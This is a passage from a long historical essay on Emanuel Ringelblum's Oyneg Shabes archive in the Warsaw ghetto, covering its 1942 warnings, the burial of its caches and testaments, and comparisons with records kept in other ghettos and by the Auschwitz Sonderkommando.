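The BBC reported Feiner's figure of 700,000 on 2 June and broadcast a longer programme on 26 June. The group monitored foreign radio and transcribed the programme. According to the Jewish Historical Institute's *June 26, 1942. BBC informs about the extermination of Polish Jews*, listeners heard that Chełmno lay 12 kilometres from the town of Koło, that the Germans killed 90 people at a time in the vans and up to 1,000 a day, and that 35,000 of the victims came from the Łódź ghetto. Szmul Zygielbojm, a Bund member of the Polish National Council in London,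 spoke directly to the people in the ghettos and told them that the world knew about their suffering.

Ringelblum wrote in his diary that the radio had reported "everything that we know well". He admitted that for months he and his friends had blamed the Polish underground, which they suspected of keeping quiet so that the Jews' tragedy would not overshadow the Poles'. Now he was jubilant. In a passage printed by Ynet, he called the group's work "a great historic mission" that had "perhaps saved hundreds of thousands of Jews", though he added that only the near future would show whether it had.

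He was partly right to claim credit. The broadcast was probably based mainly on material from the Bund, which had taken some of it from Oyneg Shabes. His suspicion of the Poles is harder to judge, because Szymanowski's report stayed in Warsaw for three months for unexplained reasons. Ynet's article argues that Jews who escaped from killing sites alerted the world before the Polish underground did, and the dates support this for Chełmno. But the article goes too far in suggesting that the underground took no real interest until long afterwards, since Szymanowski had written up the murders by 25 March.

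Gutkowski was less hopeful than Ringelblum. On 27 June, twenty-five days before the Great Deportation began, he wondered in his diary whether the slaughter would now stop and answered, "Maybe… although it's not very likely." He wrote that the Jews were "a toy in the hands of murderers".

### The November report and the Allied declaration

Even during the deportation, lies circulated alongside news of where the trains went. Abraham Lewin, who kept one of the archive's fullest diaries, noted letters supposedly from deported people who said they were working near Siedlce and doing well. According to the Jewish Historical Institute's *Great Deportation Warsaw Ghetto through the eyes of Abraham Lewin*, he also recorded an order that each of the 2,000 Jewish policemen deliver five people for deportation that day or face death. He wrote, "Future generations will not believe."

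By 21 September about 60,000 people remained in the ghetto. The survivors of the group prepared a report with other underground organisations, "Liquidation of Jewish Warsaw", dated 15 November 1942. It covered the events from 22 July to 21 September and described the camp at Treblinka. This time the report was addressed to the Allied governments as well as to the Polish government in London.

Other reports reached London that autumn, and the Polish government went public on 24 November. Press coverage was confusing. AP's *Say Polish Jews Being Massacred* (1942) gave 250,000 dead in its subheading and reported that the SS chief Heinrich Himmler had ordered half of Poland's Jews killed by the end of the year. A reader could have believed that the other half would be left alive. A day later, JTA's *Unprecedented Mass-extermination of Polish Jews; Only 40,000 Left in Warsaw Ghetto* (1942) opened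 with a figure of at least a million dead. But a report from the same period in British Foreign Office files, reproduced in The National Archives' *The Karski Report*, dates Himmler's order for half to the spring, and adds that he came to Poland in July and issued new orders aimed at destroying all of Polish Jewry.

On 10 December the Polish government sent a formal note to the Allied governments. On 17 December eleven of them, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, issued a declaration with the French National Committee. It condemned the extermination of Europe's Jews and promised to punish those responsible, but it contained no plan to rescue anyone. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the note and the declaration in a pamphlet priced at threepence.

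### What the warnings achieved

In the ten months since Winer sat down with the Wassers, the group and its partners had turned one fugitive's account into a statement that eleven governments were prepared to affirm in public. They had also obtained a promise of trials, one of Ringelblum's original aims for the archive. This was a remarkable result for a few dozen hungry people with no embassy and no radio transmitter of their own.

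The attempt to save the Jews of Warsaw failed. The Germans deported most of them within three months of the BBC broadcast, and there is no sign that the publicity delayed any of the trains. In June Ringelblum had let himself hope that perhaps hundreds of thousands might live, but by September that chance was gone.

Disbelief was part of the difficulty. Ignacy Schwarzbart, a Jewish member of the Polish National Council, read Jewish organisations in London an eyewitness account of Warsaw Jews suffocating in sealed freight cars strewn with quicklime. In JTA's *Details of Massacre of 6000 Warsaw Jews Reported by Eye Witness*, he stresses the need to remove any remaining doubts. But disbelief can't explain everything, since the governments that signed the declaration evidently believed the reports. The historian Havi Dreifuss, quoted by Ynet, distinguishes the gaps between knowing and understanding,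 between understanding and acting, and between wanting to act and being able to.

Ringelblum had trusted that good evidence would make people believe, and he was largely right. He had also hoped that belief would lead to rescue, but careful documentation could not guarantee that. Rescue required armies within reach, or governments willing to open their borders and bargain for lives. Rachel Auerbach, who survived, later said of the archive, "We had more luck saving documents than we had in saving people."

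### Ten boxes, two milk cans and a third cache

The group began preparing to hide its papers before the deportation started. The Mémorial de la Shoah writes that the Polish resistance warned the group's leaders in early summer that a mass deportation was coming. They decided to gather the papers from several places and put them somewhere safe.

Israel Lichtenstein, who was in charge of the documents, chose the Borochov school at 68 Nowolipki Street, where he had taught. Two of his former pupils, Dawid Graber and Nachum Grzywacz, helped him pack the papers into ten tin boxes and bury them in the cellar. The usual date is 3 August 1942, though The Forward's *Warsaw Ghetto Archive Coming Online* gives the night of 2 to 3 August. The work probably took more than one session. According to the Jewish Historical Institute's *Monday, 3 August, 4 PM* (2019), they buried the last section of the first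 cache that Monday, and Grzywacz wrote that they had sat up late the night before.

The group buried the second cache under the same school in two large milk cans. The cans held papers from the deportation and its aftermath, and members' personal papers from before the war. Sources disagree about when they were buried. The Jewish Historical Institute gives the beginning of February 1943. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which says Ringelblum and Lichtenstein buried the cans, gives both January and February. The catalogue of EHRI, a European network of Holocaust archives, lists documents in the cache from as late as the end of February, which would rule out the earlier dates if it is correct.

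Whatever the exact day, the danger had grown since August. On 18 January German forces had entered the ghetto to resume the deportations, and this time they met armed resistance, as Jewish Currents' *What I Read to the Dead* notes. Lewin's diary stops that week, and he almost certainly died in the same round-up.

The group buried the third cache separately, in a cylindrical metal box under 34 Świętojerska Street, in the part of the ghetto where the brushmakers' workshop stood. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum dates the burial to 18 April 1943, the day before the uprising. The Jewish Historical Institute gives 19 April but also calls it the night before the uprising, so both may be referring to the same night. The account of this burial comes from Wasser. Searchers found the first cache in 1946 and builders came upon the second in 1950, but nobody has found the third.

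### Why the number of hiding places matters

Two of the three caches therefore depended on one cellar. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the group gained by putting the third cache at a second address, and what it might have gained by using one more address.

Suppose each hiding place has a one in two chance of being lost, along with everything buried there, because the Germans discover it or nobody who knows about it survives. Suppose also that each cache in a surviving place has an independent one in five chance of rotting. A single cache's chance of surviving is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent.

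If all three are in one place, the chance of losing everything is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 50.4 per cent. With two in one place and one in another, it is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2²) × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 31.2 per cent. With each in a separate place, it is 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent.

| Where the three caches lie | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that all three survive |
|---|---|---|
| All in one place | 49.6% | 25.6% |
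| Two in one place, one in another | 68.8% | 12.8% |
| Each in its own place | 78.4% | 6.4% |

The average amount saved is 1.2 caches out of three in every row, so spreading the papers does not raise it. Spreading them makes both total loss and complete survival less likely. That was a good trade for people who feared above all that no trace of them would remain.

The real situation was worse than the model in two ways. First, the calculation treats the hiding places as independent, but German soldiers destroyed the whole district after the uprising, and only a handful of people knew where the sites were. Each extra site would also have meant more digging and another chance of being seen. Second, the caches held different documents, so if one was lost, the others could not replace it except where the group had put copies in more than one. The duplicate set that Wasser seems to have planned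 in June and July 1942 would have helped more than a third hiding place.

### The testaments

As they buried the first cache, the three men added their own wills to it. Lichtenstein's wife, the painter Gela Seksztajn, also wrote one. The writers knew their wills would be buried with the archive, so these are among the few texts in it that mention the archive itself.

Graber was nineteen. He wrote that he and the others had buried what they were "unable to cry and shriek out to the world". He longed to see the day when people would dig up "the great treasure", which he said would then scream. In the version in the Melbourne Holocaust Museum's *Showcase 16*, he hopes that it will "alert the world about what happened in the 20th century". He wanted later people to know everything, and 70 Voices' *May History Attest for Us*, on a British educational site, includes his hope that those who did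 not live through it "may be glad". Poetry in Hell's *Three Wills* also includes his hope for "a liberated socialist world".

So Graber was warning people not yet born, and he did not expect the warning to help him. "We may now die in peace. We fulfilled our mission," he wrote, before asking that history attest for the group. He could not know whether anyone would open the box, so his peace depended on having finished the job. It also depended on believing that history would go on and have room for a true account of the ghetto. Gustawa Jarecka, the writer who began the report on the deportations, had lost part of that belief. As a socialist, she had thought history moved towards decency, until she saw Germans murdering children in the street. According to Kassow's foreword to the Jewish Historical Institute's edition, she now hoped that her words might be "a stone under history's wheel" and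 push it another way.

Grzywacz was seventeen, or eighteen in some accounts. He came from a religious family and had had to leave school. He wrote while there was "terrible shooting going on in the street", and said he was proud to have helped bury the documents on the worst days. He described them as proof of persecution and of the murders committed by "the Nazi tyrants", though the passages in print ask for no particular punishment. He also wrote, "Remember, my name is Nachum Grzywacz." Graber wrote as if his death were settled, but Grzywacz said he did not know what the future would bring, or whether he would get the chance to tell the reader what happened next.

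Lichtenstein had no such doubt. "I know we shall not last," he wrote, in the extract given by 70 Voices. He wanted no thanks, memorial or praise, only to be remembered, so that his "brothers and sisters overseas" would know where his bones had gone. These readers were alive in 1942, in America or Palestine, and some of them may have known him. He asked for his wife to be remembered as a talented artist who had never been able to exhibit much of her work. He also asked for their daughter Margalit, who was twenty months old, to be remembered. She spoke perfect Yiddish, he wrote, and had the intelligence of a child of three or four.

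Lichtenstein included the detail about his daughter Margalit's Yiddish because it was true of her and of no other child, though it would be useless in court and could not warn anyone. Ringelblum had once asked readers to mention the names of forgotten jesters, and Lichtenstein was asking the same for his family. He said he pitied only the little girl, not himself or his wife.

He was also proud of the work. In Posen Library's *Last Testament*, he writes that he worked "with zeal and zest" and calls the hidden archive the best thing the group achieved. He says that only he knew the hiding place and that he had told only Wasser. This can't be literally true, since Graber and Grzywacz had dug beside him, but he may have been describing the time before they came to help. Telling Wasser mattered a great deal, because Wasser survived.

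Seksztajn's will, like her husband's, describes her life and laments the fate of Europe's Jews, according to Aish's *The Oyneg Shabbes Archive Collections*. She also put her pictures in the boxes buried in the cellar, because she wanted people to see her work and had no other way left to show it. Many dated from before the war, and some were portraits of writers and children. The pictures were of little use as evidence of German crimes, and they took up space in the tin boxes that could have held more testimony. Their inclusion shows that the group still wanted to preserve more than a record of its members' suffering.

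Later that year another text, addressed to a "faithful friend", went into the archive. Its author asks whether the words will ever come to light and then says: "Because for you, I write." JNS's *Exhibit at NY Holocaust museum* identifies him as Lejzor Czarnobroda, a young man whom the Germans killed at Treblinka, and quotes a museum official as saying that these are the only words of his that remain. However, *Diaries from the Warsaw Ghetto* (Bergman, Person and colleagues, 2023) puts a question mark beside Czarnobroda's name. It dates his memories and reflections on the deportation to some time after 2 September 1942, and the text fills about eighteen printed pages.

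If the attribution is right, the plea for a reader is part of a long account of the deportation. The writer wants company rather than a verdict or a monument, and he addresses the reader as someone already on his side. Writing to such a friend can help a writer even before anyone finds the record, because he can imagine the friend as he writes. But this writer's first question shows that he also wants a real person to read his words.

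### Words or arms

The deportation forced the ghetto's underground to decide whether to fight. When its leaders met in the first days, members of the youth movements wanted to resist even with almost no weapons. Others, including Yitzhak Schiper, feared that resistance would lead the Germans to kill everyone, when they might otherwise stop after taking some of the population. This argument was much weaker by September, after the Germans had taken most of the ghetto's people.

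Some of the fighters then criticized their own earlier work. Ringelblum recorded that their commander, Mordecai Anielewicz, greatly regretted the three years his movement had spent on education and culture, and thought its members should have been learning to use weapons. The criticism could also apply to the archive, which had taken up the time of able people over the same years.

Ringelblum did not treat it as an attack from outside, because the archive and the fighters' movements had members in common. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes his close friendship with Anielewicz and other leaders of Hashomer Hatzair. Two of them, Shmuel Breslaw and Joseph Kaplan, sat on the archive's executive committee, and Gutkowski was its link with Dror. From the autumn, Ringelblum, Wasser and Gutkowski also took part in the underground committee that coordinated the ghetto's Jewish parties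 and prepared for armed combat. Members of the archive edited that committee's paper, *Wiadomości* ("News"), which published six issues between November 1942 and January 1943.

The writers and the fighters therefore overlapped. The case for fighting rested on the knowledge that deportation meant death, which the archive's bulletins had helped to establish. Still, copying testimonies in 1941 took time that could have gone to finding weapons, and Anielewicz had a point about what the ghetto lacked when it needed to defend itself. It is doubtful that more training would have changed much, given how few weapons there were to train with. Philosophers have since disagreed over what justified the uprising, when the fighters had almost no hope of winning.

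The archive kept the posters that called for resistance, as it had kept the German posters announcing the deportation. Lichtenstein died in the first days of the fighting. Seksztajn probably died during the uprising too.

### Ringelblum's last year

Ringelblum had left the ghetto with his wife Yehudit and their son Uri in late February or March 1943 and gone into hiding outside the wall. He went back at Passover and was trapped there when the uprising began. The Germans sent him to the labour camp at Trawniki. A Polish man and a Jewish woman helped him escape, and he rejoined his family in a bunker on the property of a Polish gardener, Mieczysław Wolski, where more than thirty people were hiding.

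He kept working as a historian there, and by the end of 1943 he had filled three notebooks, 217 pages in Polish, with an essay on relations between Poles and Jews during the war. The archive had planned a study of this subject in the autumn of 1941, focused on what Poles knew about German policy towards the Jews and how they felt about it, but the group never finished it. He had no library and no access to the buried documents, so he relied on his memory, underground papers and information from contacts such as Adolf Berman, a leader of the Jewish underground outside the ghetto.

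In the essay, Ringelblum blamed the Polish police for helping to send hundreds of thousands of Jews to their deaths, and argued that Poland had done less than Western Europe to save them. But he kept to his old rule of telling the whole truth, and also wrote at length about Poles, including the Wolski family, who risked the death penalty to hide Jews. He warned readers that the material was too fresh for a final judgment and would need checking against other sources after the war.

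Later historians have disagreed about the result. Władysław Bartoszewski and Zofia Lewinówna thought that isolation, first behind the wall and then underground, had distorted Ringelblum's view of what Poles could realistically have done. Kassow finds that most of the main claims have held up well, though later research has not confirmed the comparison with Western Europe. Ringelblum had asked for this sort of correction, and even in a bunker, when almost all of his city's Jews were dead, he was writing for colleagues who would check his work.

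The Germans found the hiding place on 7 March 1944, according to the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation. Soon afterwards they took Ringelblum, Yehudit, Uri and the others from the bunker to the ruins of the ghetto and shot them. They also killed the Poles who had sheltered the group. Ringelblum had already given the notebooks to Berman, who survived the war and brought them to the Jewish Historical Institute.

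## 1940 to 1944: records made in other ghettos and in Auschwitz

Jews elsewhere in occupied Europe also kept records, under conditions very different from Ringelblum's. Some had a salary and an office in a ghetto administration, while others wrote a few steps from the gas chambers at Auschwitz. This section compares five cases by who made the record, with whose permission, for which reader and with what expectation of surviving, to give some idea of how much those conditions changed what people wrote.

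### Łódź: an office chronicle and a photographer's negatives

The Germans sealed the Łódź ghetto in the spring of 1940. Mordechai Chaim Rumkowski, whom they had appointed head of its Jewish council, controlled the ghetto closely, and his administration opened an archive department that November. From January 1941 until the end of July 1944, the department's staff compiled a chronicle of the ghetto, first in Polish and later in German. The staff included writers the Germans had deported from the west, such as Oskar Singer of Prague and Oskar Rosenfeld of Vienna. *Matters of Testimony*, Nicholas Chare and Dominic Williams's study of the writings from Auschwitz, notes that the Germans did not know about the chronicle. The staff therefore had permission only from the Jewish administration.

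A typical entry gave the weather, the day's births and deaths, suicides, food deliveries, arrests and current rumours. The chroniclers counted the people who left on each transport long before they could say where the trains went. They wrote about Rumkowski with respect and about the Germans with great caution. Ringelblum's group could criticise the Warsaw council harshly, but the Łódź chroniclers worked for their own council. Rosenfeld also kept private notebooks.

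In August 1944 the Germans sent almost everyone left in the ghetto to Auschwitz. They kept several hundred people behind to clear the empty buildings. One of them, a postman named Nachman Zonabend, hid much of the archive in a well and recovered it after the Soviet army arrived in January 1945.

Henryk Ross had a similar official position. He took identity photographs and pictures of factory goods for the administration's statistics department, which gave him a camera, film and a reason to carry them. He also used them to secretly photograph starving people and deportations. In 1944 he buried about 6,000 negatives. He later said he had expected the total destruction of Polish Jewry and wanted to leave a record of it. But he was also in the clearing squad, and he dug up the negatives in March 1945. Groundwater had ruined many of them.

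### Vilna: Herman Kruk's diary

Herman Kruk, a librarian and member of the Bund, had fled from Warsaw to Vilna in 1939. When the Germans reached Vilna in June 1941, he decided to stay and write a chronicle of the city. Nobody commissioned it, but his official job running the ghetto library gave him a place to work, an assistant to type for him and constant visitors who brought news.

Kruk learned about mass murder much earlier than Ringelblum did. In the summer of 1941 German and Lithuanian gunmen began shooting Vilna's Jews in the forest at Ponar, outside the city, and by September Kruk was writing down the accounts of people who had escaped from the pits. He also continued to record ordinary life in the ghetto, where the library celebrated lending its 100,000th book in December 1942.

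The Germans emptied the ghetto in September 1943 and sent Kruk to labour camps in Estonia, where he kept writing in small notebooks. By then he considered himself condemned, although he admitted to hoping for a miracle. On 17 September 1944, in the camp at Lagedi, he buried the notebooks in front of several other prisoners so that more than one person would know where they were. The Germans shot him the next day. One of the witnesses survived, returned and dug them up. Other parts of the diary had stayed hidden in Vilna.

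### Białystok: an archive run by fighters

Mordechai Tenenbaum, a leader of the youth movement Dror, had helped found the armed underground in Warsaw. He came to Białystok in November 1942 to organise resistance there. Zvi Mersik, another member of Dror, was already building a secret archive modelled on the one in Warsaw. Mersik died of typhus early in 1943, and Tenenbaum continued the work.

The Białystok archivists had no permission from the Germans, but Efraim Barash, the head of the Jewish council, let Tenenbaum have council papers. The rest of their material came from witnesses, including a man who had escaped from Ponar. Chare and Williams describe the archivists as more chaotic than the Warsaw group and point out that they were fighters rather than professional historians. Tenenbaum both commanded the revolt and looked after the documents, while in Warsaw the archive and the fighting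 organisation shared some members.

Tenenbaum expected to die fighting. He had the papers smuggled out of the ghetto in 1943, and a Pole outside hid them. Tenenbaum died during the uprising that August, and survivors recovered the archive after the war.

### Kovno: the council's secretary

In Kovno, Elkhanan Elkes, the physician who headed the Jewish council, encouraged people to document the ghetto. Avraham Tory, a lawyer who worked as the council's secretary, kept a diary and collected German orders as they arrived. The artist Esther Lurie drew street scenes, the engineer Zvi Kadushin took secret photographs, and members of the Jewish police wrote a history of their force.

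As in Łódź, the Jewish leadership approved the record-keeping and the Germans did not know about it. Tory wrote more frankly than the writers in Łódź because he was keeping a hidden diary, not an office bulletin that colleagues and superiors would read. In December 1942 he wrote a testament to go with the papers, saying he feared that no Jew from Kovno would be left to describe the community's end. He packed the material in five crates and buried them under a building. He escaped in the spring of 1944, returned after the Soviet army took the city that August, and managed to recover three of the crates.

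### The Sonderkommando of Auschwitz

The Sonderkommando ("special squad") were prisoners, nearly all Jews, whom the SS forced to work at the gas chambers and crematoria of Auschwitz-Birkenau. They waited with the victims in the undressing rooms, dragged the bodies out of the gas chambers, pulled gold teeth, cut off the women's hair, burned the corpses and ground up the bones. About 2,000 men did this work in all. Chare and Williams count about eighty survivors.

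These men had better reason than anyone in the ghettos to expect death, because they had seen the killing. The SS had murdered apparently all of the previous squad in December 1942. On 24 February 1944 they removed more than half of the current one, and those men also died. Some historians still repeat a story that the SS killed every squad after three or four months. Chare and Williams reject it, because experienced workers were too useful to replace so often. The five writers whose names are known all lived into the autumn of 1944, but they were right to expect death, since four of them died before the camp's liberation.

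Members of the squad needed both privileges and help to write. They could scavenge food that the victims had brought, and they slept in less crowded quarters than other prisoners, so they had the strength to write. Prisoners who sorted the victims' luggage gave them paper, pens and ink. Their block orderly arranged a bunk by the window for light, and several men searched constantly for wax to seal the packages.

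### Zalman Gradowski: letters to a finder

The Germans deported Zalman Gradowski from the Grodno region to Auschwitz in December 1942 and killed his parents and his wife on arrival. His earliest notebook, which may date from 1943, describes the journey to the camp. According to the Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum's *From the Heart of Hell* (2018), a later manuscript in three parts opens with an address to the moon. Gradowski then describes the selection of 24 February 1944 and the murder of almost 4,000 Jews from the Theresienstadt ghetto on the night of 8 to 9 March.

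Gradowski wrote for a stranger, whom he called "free citizen of the world", and asked that reader to avenge the dead. In both manuscripts, he also asked the finder to contact his relatives in America. In the opening lines reproduced in *Zalmen Gradowski's Letter to the World from the Auschwitz Sonderkommando*, he said he was writing in despair and did not believe he would live.

A letter Gradowski added on 6 September 1944 is partly a defence of the Special Squad. He says its members had long wanted to revolt and end their work, but other prisoners had held them back. He thought the revolt might come "today or tomorrow". Birkbeck's *The Special Squad uprising* places this letter one day before the revolt of 7 October, but it is dated a month before, and that gap fits his complaint about delays. The foreword to *The Last Consolation Vanished*, an English edition of Gradowski's writings, sides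 with him, arguing that the camp's mainly communist underground could wait for the Red Army because its members were not the people arriving to be gassed each day.

The revolt was a hurried, disorganized attempt by men the SS were about to kill. They set fire to one crematorium and broke out of another. About 450 members of the squad, probably including Gradowski, died in the fighting or in the reprisals.

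Shlomo Dragon, a survivor of the squad, knew where one of Gradowski's packages lay and dug it up for Soviet investigators on 5 March 1945. The museum says it was buried at Crematorium III, but Chare and Williams say it was near Crematorium II. The prisoners' numbering may explain the difference, because their second crematorium is the one historians now call the third. The investigators, who wanted evidence of crimes, ignored Gradowski's request about his relatives and took the papers to the Soviet Union. A young Pole found the other manuscript and sold it to Chaim Wolnerman, a local Jew about to leave for Palestine. Wolnerman worked out the author's name from a simple number code in the text, then wrote to the relatives as Gradowski had asked.

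### Leib Langfus: the end of one town

Leib Langfus had been a religious judge in Maków Mazowiecki, a small town north of Warsaw. In Birkenau he filled most of a notebook with an account in Yiddish of how the Germans deported the town's Jews in December 1942. He called it *The Deportation*. In one chapter, "False trickery", he explained how the Germans persuaded people that they were going to a work camp. He also described the deaths of his wife and son and his despair at being unable to protect the boy.

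Slate's *Pages from the Scrolls of Auschwitz Buried by the Sonderkommando* (2016) treats the chapter divisions as a sign that Langfus had thought about how to make the events clear to later readers. This is a fair inference, since a man who only wanted to unburden himself would not have needed chapter titles. Langfus also strongly influenced others in the squad. Raster (2005), a Dutch literary magazine, describes a religious group that formed around him, although his writings show serious doubts about God.

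Gustaw Borowczyk, a young man from the town of Oświęcim, dug up the notebook in April 1945. He could not read Yiddish, so he put it in the family attic, where it stayed until his brother took it to the museum in 1970. A man cutting the grass found another manuscript in 1952. The researcher Esther Mark identified its unnamed author as Langfus. The original has since gone missing. According to Holocaust Controversies' *The contemporary Sonderkommando handwritings* (2015), it is the only manuscript in the main early edition of these texts whose original is no longer available to researchers.

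### Zalman Lewental: historian and archivist

Zalman Lewental came from Ciechanów and joined the squad in January 1943. He wrote the squad's most detailed history, which covers the plans for the revolt and how far the revolt fell short of them. He finished his account of the revolt soon afterward and used it to commemorate particular men who had died.

Lewental then kept writing. Water damaged the manuscript, and conservators later separated the pages without noting their order, but he had numbered them, and Chare and Williams used the numbers to restore the order. Page 93 is about events in 1939, so he had turned from the revolt to stories of how people came to be in Auschwitz. Chare and Williams suggest in Slate that writing had become a way for him to continue resisting.

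Lewental also saved other people's records. In July 1961 searchers found a diary from the Łódź ghetto buried near Crematorium III, with his commentary beside it. The diary's owner had presumably carried it to Auschwitz, and Lewental had kept it from being burned. In 1945 a Soviet doctor had found the diary of Rywka Lipszyc, a teenage girl from Łódź, in the same area. Part of the ghetto's record survived because prisoners at the crematoria buried it.

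In a damaged passage, Lewental told his readers that they did not want to believe the truth and would later look for excuses not to. He wrote even though he expected people to resist the evidence, whereas Ringelblum had thought good evidence would convince the world.

A find in October 1962 included a list, pencilled in Polish, of the people killed in October 1944. Its compiler gave the date, the number, whether they were men, women or children, where they came from and which crematorium was used. He also recorded the shooting of 460 men of the squad after the revolt. The list is as dry as the Łódź Chronicle, and a court could use it as evidence.

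### Two letters home

Chaim Herman, whom the Germans had deported from France, wrote in French to his wife and daughter. In the extract on 70 Voices, he says that the squad does not have long to live and that his only regret is that he can't see them once more. He gave his wife bank details and told her never to travel to Poland. In February 1945 Andrzej Zaorski, a 21-year-old volunteer doctor, saw a sealed glass bottle on a heap of human ashes, with the letter perfectly preserved inside. He took it to the French embassy in Warsaw because he saw it simply as a letter to be delivered.

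Marcel Nadjari, a merchant from Thessaloniki who had fought in the Greek army, wrote to friends in Greece late in 1944. He put the pages in a thermos flask, wrapped it in a leather pouch and buried it near Crematorium III. The Forward's *How Scientists Deciphered Wrenching Lost Letters From Doomed Jews At Auschwitz* prints a full English translation from the German. Nadjari described the building in order, from the undressing room to the ovens, and said that one person left about 640 grams of ash. He counted some 600,000 Jews from Hungary, well above the roughly 438,000 that historians estimate were deported from there that spring and summer, but he had no way of keeping an exact tally.

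Much of the letter is about private business. He left the family property to his friend Misko, asked him to look after a cousin, and wanted the cousin to have his dead sister's piano. He admitted he had often thought of joining the victims in the gas chamber, and said the wish for revenge had stopped him. In a damaged passage he seems to say that he told the truth to people whose fate was already certain, an act the SS punished with death.

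The historian Pavel Polian, who worked on the letter, told Breitenbach that Nadjari was the only one of the five to write openly about revenge (*Suffering the 'mind cannot imagine'*, 2017). But Gradowski also wrote openly about revenge, in his appeal to his reader. Nadjari's wish was more personal, though, because he wanted to avenge his parents and sister himself.

He believed that no Jews were left in Europe and that he would soon die. But he slipped in among the prisoners whom the SS marched out of the camp in January 1945, and he survived. He wrote a memoir and emigrated to the United States in 1951. As far as anyone knows, he never mentioned the flask before he died in New York in 1971.

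### How imaging made Nadjari's letter readable

In October 1980, students found the flask, which had been in wet ground for thirty-six years. Readers of Greek could make out only 10 to 15 per cent of the text. In 2013 a Russian computer specialist, Aleksandr Nikitjaev, began a year's work on digital images of the pages. *How we recovered text from manuscript found in the 80's*, an account by the people who processed the images, says that eleven of the twelve scans were completely unreadable at the start.

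The method uses differences in colour between faded ink and stained paper that look equally dark. A digital image stores each point as three numbers, for red, green and blue light. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stained paper measures 150, 110 and 80, and the ink on it 130, 110 and 100. Both average about 113, so an ordinary grey copy shows a blank page. But the paper measures 20 higher than the ink in red light, and a program can increase that difference until the strokes stand out as black.

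After this treatment every sheet had readable passages, and Polian says scholars can now read 85 to 90 per cent of the letter. The treatment can't restore ink that has gone completely, so gaps remain, and readers should be careful with the sentences around them.

### The photographs of August 1944

The manuscripts were for readers after the war, but in August 1944 several members of the squad tried to reach people who might still act. That summer up to 16,000 deportees arrived on some days, according to Kilian (2026), while the ovens and pits could dispose of an average of 11,000 to 12,000 bodies a day. The squad was burning many of the dead in the open air, where the bodies could be photographed.

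Alter Fajnzylberg, who was there, later described how five men shared the work. They hid a camera in a bucket. David Szmulewski watched from the roof of Crematorium V while others looked out for guards, and a Greek Jew known as Alex took the pictures. He took two from inside the gas chamber, and they show men of the squad among bodies at a burning pit, framed by the dark doorway. Another picture, of women undressing among trees, is tilted because he could not raise the camera to his eye. He aimed too high for the last one, which shows only branches and sky.

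Szmulewski remembered the four photographs being taken within half an hour, but the shadows in them suggest a longer interval. According to one analysis, Alex photographed the women in the morning and the pit in the afternoon. If so, the photographs would show the same transport before and after the people in it were murdered.

Yad Vashem considers the photographer's identity uncertain. Several historians think he was Alberto Errera, a Greek officer who died in the camp that same month. Kilian also asks whether the idea came from the squad or from the camp's resistance movement.

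Helena Dantón, who worked in the SS canteen, carried the film out in a toothpaste tube. Political prisoners sent a note with it, dated 4 September, to the Polish underground in Kraków. They explained what the pictures showed, suggested sending enlargements further, and asked for two more rolls of film as fast as possible, so they were evidently planning to continue. The underground's printer cropped the dark doorway from the pictures of the pit to make the figures easier to see, which removed the evidence of where the photographer had stood and of the danger he was in. The museum learned of the uncropped versions only in 1985.

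### What chance preserved

Estimates of how much the squad wrote vary. Slate counts eight finds by five known authors between 1945 and 1980, and Polian counts nine documents. *Scrolls of Auschwitz*, a page on a website about the Auschwitz escapee Rudolf Vrba, gives almost twenty. Some of the difference probably comes from different ways of counting anonymous and separate texts. More writings once existed. When Zaorski found his bottle, local people were digging through the ashes for valuables and had no reason to keep paper.

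So the surviving texts may not be typical, and the comparison that follows rests on a small number of lucky finds.

| Record | Permission | Intended reader | Expectation of death | Hiding and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łódź Chronicle | Jewish administration; Germans unaware | Future readers, but superiors too | Grew with each deportation | Zonabend hid it in a well and recovered it in 1945 |
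| Ross's negatives | Official job, secret pictures | People after the war | High by 1944 | Ross buried them and dug them up |
| Kruk's diary | None for the diary | Future generations | Near certain by 1944 | A witness to the burial returned for the last notebooks |
| Białystok archive | Help from the council's head | Survivors and later Jews | Tenenbaum expected to die fighting | A Pole hid it; survivors recovered it |
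| Tory's papers, Kovno | Council's encouragement | Later Jews and a court | Serious fear, with some hope of escape | Tory buried five crates and recovered three |
| Sonderkommando texts | None | Strangers, relatives, friends | Almost certain | Chance finds and one survivor's memory, 1945 to 1980 |
| Sonderkommando photographs | None | The underground and the Allies | Almost certain | Dantón smuggled them out within weeks |

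Official permission had the clearest effect. It gave people in Łódź the means to record almost every day for three and a half years, more regularly than any secret writer, but they had to be restrained in what they wrote about Rumkowski. That restraint came from writing for the office, and officials who also worked in secret could avoid it, as Ross and Tory did.

The chance of surviving mostly affected the practical arrangements for recovering the records. Ross and Tory could hope to dig up their own material, so they did not have to rely on a stranger. Kruk needed witnesses, and Gradowski and Nadjari had to tell whoever found their pages what to do with them. Nadjari's letter begins by asking the finder, in three languages, to take it to a Greek consulate.

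The Sonderkommando prisoners wrote about more than their own suffering or guilt. They produced a town's history in chapters, a study of a failed revolt, a table of the dead and a prose address to the moon. Primo Levi, the Italian writer who had survived Auschwitz, expected from them "a lament, a curse, an expiation" and an attempt to justify themselves. He was partly right, since the writers do curse the Germans, and Gradowski and Nadjari do justify themselves. The psychoanalyst Dori Laub argued that nobody inside the event could stand far enough outside it to bear witness. His claim is hard to reconcile with these texts, unless bearing witness requires a detachment that few survivors have had either.

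In the camp's last days, Abraham Levite, a prisoner outside the squad, and a group of friends planned an anthology of writing by Jewish deportees. According to K.'s *A Yiddish Text from Auschwitz. An Underground Manuscript*, only Levite's introduction has survived.

Members of the squad faced nearly the same odds of survival, so certainty of death can't explain why one man wrote a history and another arranged for the care of a piano. The readers they could imagine seem to explain more. Herman had a wife and daughter in France, and Nadjari had friends in a country he knew was free again, so they wrote letters. Langfus and Lewental had lost their families and communities, and they wrote history for readers they did not know. Gradowski, who had relatives in New York and nobody left at home, did both.

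## 1945 to 2026: what was recovered and how it has been used

### A search without money

As far as historians know, three members of Oyneg Shabes survived the war. Rachel Auerbach left the ghetto on 9 March 1943 and worked outside it as a secretary, passing as a Pole. Majchrowska recounts in *We must find the Archive!* that Hersh Wasser jumped from a train to Treblinka that year. He and his wife Bluma then hid in the north of Warsaw.

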